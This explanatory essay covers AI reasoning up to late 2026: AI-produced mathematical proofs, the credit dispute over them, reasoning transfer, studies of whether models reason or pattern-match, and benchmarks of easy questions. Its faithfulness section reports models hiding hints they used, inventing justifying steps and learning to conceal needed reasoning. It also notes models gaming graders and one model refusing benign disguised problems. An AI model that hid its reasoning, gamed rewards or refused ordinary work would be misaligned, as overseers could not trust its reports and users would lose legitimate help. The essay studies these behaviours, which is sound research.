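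On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts covering 372 groups of problems. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a method for an old problem in computer science, finding the links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight (its minimum spanning tree). The method runs in time proportional to the size of the network and uses no random choices. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came in November.

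### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous rather than as separate molecules. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for a solution. The official statement has four versions, of which A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D require a proof that a flow can blow up and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

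Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had done much of the preparatory work. While most specialists were looking for blowups with computer simulations, they built them by hand from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so their method did not meet the prize's requirements.

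On 1 September 2026, staff at OpenAI heard rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. They had a new internal model in training, and they set teams of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff gave different versions of each problem to different teams and added some easier problems. One of the easier problems was blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

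Because of that success, the staff decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from the other problems, showed them the Euler solution, urged the groups to try different approaches, and later switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. It finished after 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite.

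People chose the problem, divided it up, decided where to use the computing power and passed ideas between groups. The agents worked out the construction and proved that it blows up. The European Mathematical Society (2026) stressed that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum", because it follows a strategy closely related to the one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested.

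The dispute over credit involves Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge. They had been using several companies' AI models to extend the Madrid strategy to smooth forces, and they announced a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force about 12 hours before OpenAI's news. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that he also asked whether his private work in Codex had contributed.

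OpenAI acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen their work, but said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different. Howlett notes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the approaches to the Euler problem do differ, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

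The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their strategy and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour that someone else's AI had succeeded probably mattered more, because it led OpenAI to start the attempt, on which it spent several million dollars. If private information did reach OpenAI, that would change who deserves credit for choosing the direction, but it wouldn't mean that people had done the reasoning in the 88 hours that followed.

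Some experts complained that the agents had solved the less interesting half of the problem. Howlett described the outside force as contrived and unlike anything in nature in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Three mathematicians had just proved that the method could never work without such a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that "the most important problem is unsolved". That problem was solved about two months later. On 20 November, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had found a blowup with no outside force, making heavy use of AI.

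### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block products instead of eight. Using the same method to multiply the blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω (omega). It is at least 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

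By 2026 researchers had lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371177. Many hoped the true value was 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

In early October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts from polynomials, which take far fewer multiplications to multiply than matrices do. The product of a polynomial with *a* coefficients and one with *b* coefficients has *a* + *b* − 1 coefficients, and about that many ordinary multiplications are enough to find it. The simplest polynomial products are also the simplest matrix products, because multiplying a polynomial by a constant is the same as multiplying a row of numbers by that constant. Reducing the number of multiplications needed for polynomials can therefore reduce the number needed for matrices.

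Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives the clearest view of where the saving comes from. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂, ..., P₍c+1₎. Instead of doing c + 1 multiplications, we do only c, multiplying A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable. If we shift these products into line and add them, everything in the middle cancels:

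AP₁ − z^c · AP₍c+1₎

For large enough c, the two remaining terms occupy separate stretches of coefficients, so we can read off AP₁. Subtracting it from the first product gives AP₂, and the other products follow in the same way. This alone saves no work, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the original. But the two terms now have a gap of zeros between them, and the useful part of one more product fits inside it. As a result, c multiplications give c + 2 products. OpenAI's proof contained a version of this trick that got three products from one multiplication, and Pass generalised it.

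By repeating the construction in many variables, Pass could reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, just below the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261. When c is very large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

OpenAI's system had proved that such methods must exist without constructing one. The proof used a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s for comparing problems of this kind by assigning numbers to them. People did much of the follow-up work. Pass wrote down an explicit algorithm, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The original proof covered complex numbers, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it to every field, meaning every number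 system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation that covers all fields. None of this will speed up real computers, because the constants hidden in the formula are enormous.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients could get below 9/4, though a different method might still have reached 2. On 24 November OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, 111 pages long, that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the idea in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink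 below a certain size, so no such algorithm can exist. OpenAI checked the value of the exponent in Lean.

The two proofs are evidence that these systems can do more than finish what people have nearly finished. The October proof started from a different place than the family of methods specialists had spent decades refining, and the November proof gave an answer that many of them had not expected. But both proofs depend heavily on concepts that people invented, especially Strassen's.

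### Did anyone have to understand reasoning first?

In 2019 Bengio expected machines to need new kinds of network before they could reason. He wanted networks that learned causal models and had separate parts that could recombine to deal with new situations. Neither idea became the main approach, and today's reasoning models descend from the standard transformer of 2017. Many of them send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, but developers adopted that design mainly to save computation, and the sub-networks don't correspond neatly to separate mechanisms in the world.

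Bengio was right about attention and, in a sense, right that bigger models alone would not be enough. Developers also had to let the models write out their steps and reward them for correct answers. But both are training techniques, and neither required a theory of how reasoning works.

The systems also became good at the kind of recombination that Bengio found missing. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to search 38 groups of results from OpenAI's October release for new ideas, and repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings. For example, one proof about an algebraic object called Thompson's group F uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points.

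Machines can acquire skills that no one has explained to them, as people often do. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs had resisted automation. Programmers who tried to write down rules for seeing had failed for the same reason. Learning from examples avoids the problem because nobody has to state the rules, and training by reward requires only a way to recognise success.

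Polanyi's paradox applies even to mathematics, where all the rules for a valid step are explicit, because those rules don't tell anyone which of countless valid steps is worth taking. Mathematicians develop a feeling for that over years, and they can explain only part of it. Older theorem-proving programs had only the rules, and were soon overwhelmed by the number of possible steps. Reasoning models seem to have acquired something like the mathematicians' feeling from human proofs and from practice. What the models have learned is no easier to put into words than what people know, so researchers can't fully explain what they have built.

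Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computers became cheaper. Sutton called the lesson bitter because people like to see their own understanding of a problem reflected in the solution.

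Reasoning models fit the second half of this argument well. DeepSeek's model picked up habits such as checking its work because those habits earned rewards, and OpenAI's agents solved a problem about fluids with a general-purpose model. Reasoning models fit the first half less well. No one programmed fluid dynamics into the agents, but they drew on human knowledge from the enormous amount of writing they had trained on, and they could look up more. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models were not a clear case of his lesson for this reason, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The results in mathematics give him some support, since the great advance after 2024 came from letting models practise.

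### Where answers are hard to check

Practice requires a reward for every attempt, and no program can reliably score legal arguments or medical advice. Developers can use experts' ratings or have another model grade each answer against a list of criteria. Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and both methods are less accurate than a program that can check the answer. A model can also learn to earn high scores without getting better at the task.

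Developers can get by with weaker rewards if reasoning learned on mathematics and code carries over to other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. It often lost some of its other abilities when it learned by imitating written solutions, but when it learned by reinforcement, its gains carried over to areas such as science questions, coding and planning. Those tasks are still very different from practising law.

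In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of task and found that reinforcement learning on one kind does not always improve performance on others. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text they first learn from, even when trained on other subjects. They mostly improved at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables only when they practised those tasks.

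The evidence from the professions is harder to interpret, but it is more encouraging for medicine than for law. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), doctors wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations. The company's reasoning model o3 met 60% of them, weighted by importance, compared with 32% for an earlier model that did not reason at length. The two models also differed in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning alone. *LEXam* (Yu Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on hundreds of law-school exams and found that they struggled most with open questions that needed several steps of legal argument. Those models were from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

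Mathematics provides some of the best evidence from 2026, because only part of it can be checked automatically. Systems that produce flawless proofs with an automatic checker still make ordinary mistakes without one. Only half of the 38 groups of results that Xie studied were labelled as having their main theorem formalised in Lean. Maier reports that OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error, and all three were among the results without a formal proof.

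Lean doesn't check whether a proof is readable either, and the models are noticeably worse at writing readable proofs than correct ones. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he described one of their own papers as "AI slop", although it was correct. DeepSeek's model had shown the same pattern on a much smaller scale, giving right answers in a mix of languages. Tao (2026) had warned on 3 September that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He thought the answer would matter little for weather forecasting or other applications, and that its value lay largely in what mathematicians would learn while working towards it.

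Open research also involves deciding what to study and inventing the concepts to study it with. In September, OpenAI's staff made most of the decisions about what to study. As for new concepts, Xie found many new devices in the proofs but no new theory comparable to the greatest of the past century. That may already be changing. In *The Singularity*, Woit (2026) quotes Alpöge on a further set of results in number theory, for which Alpöge had searched for and eventually found "the right definition". Woit couldn't find the definition in anything Alpöge had released. He thought AI had transformed pure mathematics beyond recognition, but he called that a "very narrow field" and was still waiting for the change to reach theoretical physics.

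## Do the models reason, or do they match patterns?

Some critics accept that language models solve hard problems but deny that the models reason their way to the solutions. They think a model matches each problem to similar ones in its training text and imitates what it finds there. Researchers at Apple argued this in two widely discussed studies, in 2024 and 2025, and both drew detailed replies.

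Much depends on what counts as a pattern. A model that recalls a memorised answer is matching patterns in a crude sense. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the earlier Apple study, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) allowed that models can also match abstract steps of reasoning. But the more abstract a pattern is, the more it looks like a rule, and applying a rule to a new case is an ordinary example of reasoning, so the claim that models only match patterns is meaningful only if it predicts particular mistakes.

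There are really three questions here, and they need different evidence:

- Do a model's answers survive changes that should not matter, such as new names in a word problem?
- Do the steps that a model writes out cause its answer?
- Does the process resemble human thought?

Asking whether a model reasons can mean asking whether its answers stay the same when irrelevant details change, whether its written steps cause its answers, or whether it works like a person. A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. For example, a pocket calculator gives the same sum whether the numbers stand for apples or dollars, but it writes no steps and works nothing like a person. A student who copies an answer and then invents working for it has written steps that did not cause the answer.

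### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a well-known failure. A 2018 paper reported on a network that was highly accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Rulers often appeared in the training images of malignant lesions but not of benign ones, and the people who trained the network did not notice this at first.

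This is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the standard account by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Training only reduces error, so if a ruler in the photograph predicts the label as well as the lesion's border does, training doesn't favour the border. An ordinary test won't expose the problem, because test photographs from the same clinics contain the same rulers. To find it, someone has to photograph the same lesion with and without a ruler and see whether the model's answer changes.

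### Changing the details of a problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues applied this idea to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same reasoning. They then made a harder set by adding a detail to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

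The study tested 25 models. These four show the range of scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The researchers concluded that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. But the evidence from changing the names and numbers in questions is weak. A model that gets 85% of such questions right in the long run will usually score between 78% and 92% on a random set of 100, so a fall of a few points may be noise. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant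 change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of those eight. Apple's researchers had conceded that their results would not be significant under another group's assumptions.

The fall caused by irrelevant details is far too large to dismiss this way. A better objection is that school problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a careful reader might suspect that small kiwis shouldn't be counted. The study had no human comparison group to check this. But some mistakes are harder to excuse. When asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview calculated last year's bill.

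The study also gave an early sign that reasoning models would do better. Most models did worse when the researchers added one or two further conditions that did affect the answer. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 79% to 42% when two were added, but o1-preview, one of the earliest reasoning models, stayed between 92% and 96% throughout.

Letting models write programs did not solve the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared methods on the same kind of altered questions, and one that hands the arithmetic to a Python program was the least robust. Even when the program runs correctly, the answer can still be wrong because the model misunderstood the question and wrote the wrong program.

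*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 2026 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination whose text had been disguised in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the problem into a grid that has to be read in a zigzag. Each problem kept its meaning, and where a disguise needed a key, the researchers supplied one that a person could apply with pen and paper. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to process the strange text, which the researchers suspect its safety filters mistook for an attack. The open models also did much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with average losses of up to 54%.

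So the best models of 2026 are much less sensitive to surface changes than the 2024 word-problem results suggest. The comparison is limited, though, because the disguised problems kept their original answers, so a model that had memorised an answer could still use it after decoding the text. Some disguises also tested reading more than reasoning. Gemini scored 99% on one year's problems when the text snaked across the grid in rows, but 65% when it snaked up and down in columns. None of these 2026 studies repeated the test with irrelevant details, so the score drops from that test remain findings about the 2024 models.

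### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. A stricter test changes a rule, so that a model has to adapt a method it knows. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. For example, they swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, changed the tuning of a guitar, and invented a version of the programming language Python that counts positions in a list from one instead of zero.

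Their clearest example is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3, carries 1, and gets 63 instead of the familiar 62. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9, even when it wrote out its steps. It mostly understood the instruction, since it named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used, as one would expect if its success depended partly on how often such sums appeared in its training text.

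But GPT-4 did more than recite. When it was given 16 worked examples, its score in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Across many variations, cases that were easier under the normal rules were also easier under the altered ones, which suggests that some skill carried over. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite. They also admitted that people might do worse under altered rules if they had little time.

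GPT-4 predates reasoning models, so its base-9 score is now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it tests for the kind of recombination that Bengio found missing in 2019, and researchers can use it without knowing exactly what was in the training data.

### The collapse on larger puzzles

In a later Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules, with 25 attempts at each size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum.

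On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of all the models fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, though they were well below their token limits. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, made almost no difference.

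*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One complaint was that models ran out of space to list their moves. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse there. Lawsen accepted this and argued that the models stopped long lists early even though they had room to continue. But stopping early doesn't produce illegal moves, and on eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40.

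Lawsen was right about the River Crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents must cross in a small boat without any actor being left with a rival's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had scored the models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from a revised version of the paper, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Their main finding still held because models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

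In the most interesting reply, Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Apple's researchers answered that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. Both points seem logically sound to me.

The programs show that the models knew the method and failed to carry it out, but they don't show that a model could devise a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

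Small errors may explain much of the collapse. Suppose again that a model gets 99% of its steps right and never repairs a mistake:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The result looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is equally good at every move. Half of all attempts would contain an error within the first 69 moves, roughly where Apple found the errors. The fit isn't exact. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, so its error rate must have risen on longer puzzles. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea more carefully. It labelled ten disks in a random order, to rule out memorised solutions, and asked for only the first part of the move list. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating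 small errors would produce.

Apple's researchers had rejected a related explanation because the collapse remained when they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. But removing that randomness doesn't prevent errors in the network's internal calculations. Such errors have a harder time explaining the River Crossing results, since Claude went wrong after about four moves. Apple's researchers suspected that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, which would suggest that the model depends on familiar examples.

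In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. These models handled larger puzzles than earlier models did, but still failed abruptly beyond some size. The study treats an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that a model is not really reasoning. This is a poor inference, because a small, steady error rate produces the same curve.

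*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on a different task, based on logic circuits. Without tools, Sol solved all ten of the shallowest problems and Opus solved six, but the accuracy of both collapsed on much deeper ones. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow problems and did far better on the deep ones. This removes much of the practical worry about long calculations, since people also use computers for them, but it doesn't show that the models can reliably follow long procedures unaided.

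### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects the computation behind the answer. A model must use some of its written reasoning to reach answers that need a long calculation, because it can't fit that calculation into one pass through its layers. But rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to report everything that influenced them.

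In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models rely on the reasoning they write out. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Larger models depended less on their written steps for most tasks, presumably because they could already answer without them.

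In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

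These hints were easy to use without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR made the hints complicated enough that models had to work through them, and the models then nearly always showed that they were using the hints. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly distinguished reasoning that a model needs for its computation from reasoning that merely justifies an answer. In their experiments, models could learn to hide the reasoning they needed, but only with substantial help.

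The text also affects a model when it shouldn't. When Golikov and colleagues asked open models to solve several unrelated problems in a row, accuracy on the last one fell, and the models were still giving some of their attention to the earlier problems. Written steps can therefore influence an answer without fully or accurately describing how the model reached it. They are likely to describe this best when the problem is too hard to solve without writing.

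### Steps inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model. They identified patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, traced how these patterns affect one another, and checked those effects by altering the patterns.

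Researchers asked a model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model, activity for "Dallas" led to activity for "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" pattern with the one for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had reached its answer through an intermediate step that it never wrote down, rather than by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. This is evidence against the view that models only match surface patterns in text.

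The same methods showed that the model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it computed that answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that it ends in 5, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. In another test, researchers gave the model a suggested answer to a calculation that was too hard for it, and it worked backwards from that answer to invent a step that would lead to it.

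These examples show that both real and made-up intermediate steps occur, but not how common either is. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the mechanism. The method also explains one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write many thousands.

### Does it resemble human thought?

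The addition example suggests that a model can reach the same answer as a person by an unusual method. People's explanations of their own thinking are also unreliable. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. An inaccurate explanation therefore does not show that no reasoning took place.

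Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that the bigger difference between models and people is in the pattern of their mistakes. A model may answer a question perfectly and then fail when someone rewords it in a way people would consider equivalent. She attributes this partly to models learning differently from people, who explore the world with their bodies, intervene in it and care what happens. She concludes that whatever picture of the world the models have, it is not like ours. The evidence supports her claim that they differ from us, but a process can be unlike human thought and still be reasoning.

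### What new proofs settle

The mathematical results of 2026 look like a decisive answer to the critics. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026, so the models could not simply have recalled one from their training text. The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the new proof as correct. The result also meets the 2024 definition of logical reasoning by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which is using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal.

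Search helps these systems find proofs, but they can't succeed just by generating huge numbers of attempts and keeping whatever passes the checker. If there were ten plausible choices at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible arguments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Something has to pick out the promising ones, and in these systems the models do most of the picking. The proofs reuse known methods, but human mathematicians rely on such methods too, so this isn't evidence that the models don't reason.

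The proofs don't show that the models reason consistently elsewhere. A checker discards failed attempts, so one published proof is little evidence of how often a single attempt goes wrong. The tests with kiwis and disks measured that failure rate, which matters to someone who asks a chatbot a medical question because they usually get a single attempt that no checker has reviewed.

The proofs also don't show that written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lean confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, however the model came up with it. This hardly matters in mathematics, because the lines themselves justify the conclusion. It matters much more when a model recommends a treatment or turns down a loan, because no program can check the reasons it gives, and those reasons may leave out what actually led to the decision.

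## Why do strong models still fail at things most people find easy?

In November 2026, a team at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign in several colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when the researchers counted only consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

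The team collected failures that people had posted on social media, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or careful looking, and embarrassing for a strong model to get wrong. The researchers then wrote variants that changed the names or layout but required the same skill, and kept those that at least one model failed. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the team kept only those that at least three of them solved. After an audit removed unclear questions, 136 groups of four questions remained.

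Every question had to be one that some model got wrong, so these scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Even if models missed only one easy question in ten thousand, a researcher could still collect 544 misses by testing enough questions. The selection most affects the scores of the models the team used for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those models, got only 60% on a single try. Sixteen of the 18 main models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team couldn't have selected for those models' mistakes, although the newer models may share weaknesses with their predecessors.

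On the original questions that were kept, a person was right 91% of the time and typically took about a minute. The best models were more accurate on a single try, even though the team had deliberately kept questions that people could solve and models sometimes couldn't. Across all the candidate questions, people were most accurate on images (84%) and least accurate on maths and symbol manipulation (76%). The models' scores ran the other way, from 98% on maths to 83% on images, which fits Moravec's paradox, at least in this hand-picked set.

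### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each simple step of a job right 97% of the time, and a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. It would then complete a five-step job without error about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), so about one job in seven would contain a mistake.

That figure happens to match the 86% in *Humanity's First Exam*, but Kelly and colleagues used a much stricter measure. A model passed a group of questions only if it answered all four versions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. A model with 97% accuracy would do that only 61% of the time if its errors were independent (0.97¹⁶). The best five models did far better than 61% because their errors were concentrated in certain groups.

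In the extreme case of clustering, a model always misses the same 3% of questions and always gets the others right. It scores 97% on a single try. If someone picks one question at random and asks it five times, the chance of five right answers is also 97%, because the model's result on a given question never changes. If someone asks five different questions instead, the chance falls to 86%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on the benchmark, is close to this extreme. It answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly all four times. It failed about 2% of the questions every time, and asking again would have corrected very few of its answers. Weaker models are less consistent. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 84% right at least once in four tries but only 53% all four times, so a second attempt helps much more with a cheap model than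 with the best one.

Errors cluster much less across different versions of a question. Astra passed all four versions in 92% of the groups, close to the roughly 90% (0.975⁴) expected if its failures were independent. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed only one of the four versions. Different models also tended to fail the same one. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers.

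Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solved at least one version at least once in nearly every group. This is a weak test, because a model that fails the neon sign every time can still pass by reading a whiteboard correctly. The results support the narrower conclusion that the models have the general skill but fail when something about a particular picture or wording interferes with it. Such failures are harder to predict than those caused by a missing skill.

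### Are people uneven too?

Researchers use the term "uneven capability" for strong performance on some tasks alongside failure on others that people find similar or easier. In her 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell calls it "jagged intelligence" and contrasts it with human ability, where skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. A bar exam is useful because someone who passes it can probably also do a good deal of legal work that it didn't cover. But the exam's designers assumed that candidates had not memorised large parts of the internet, and a language model may have done roughly that. If so, an employer can infer much less about the model's related skills from its score.

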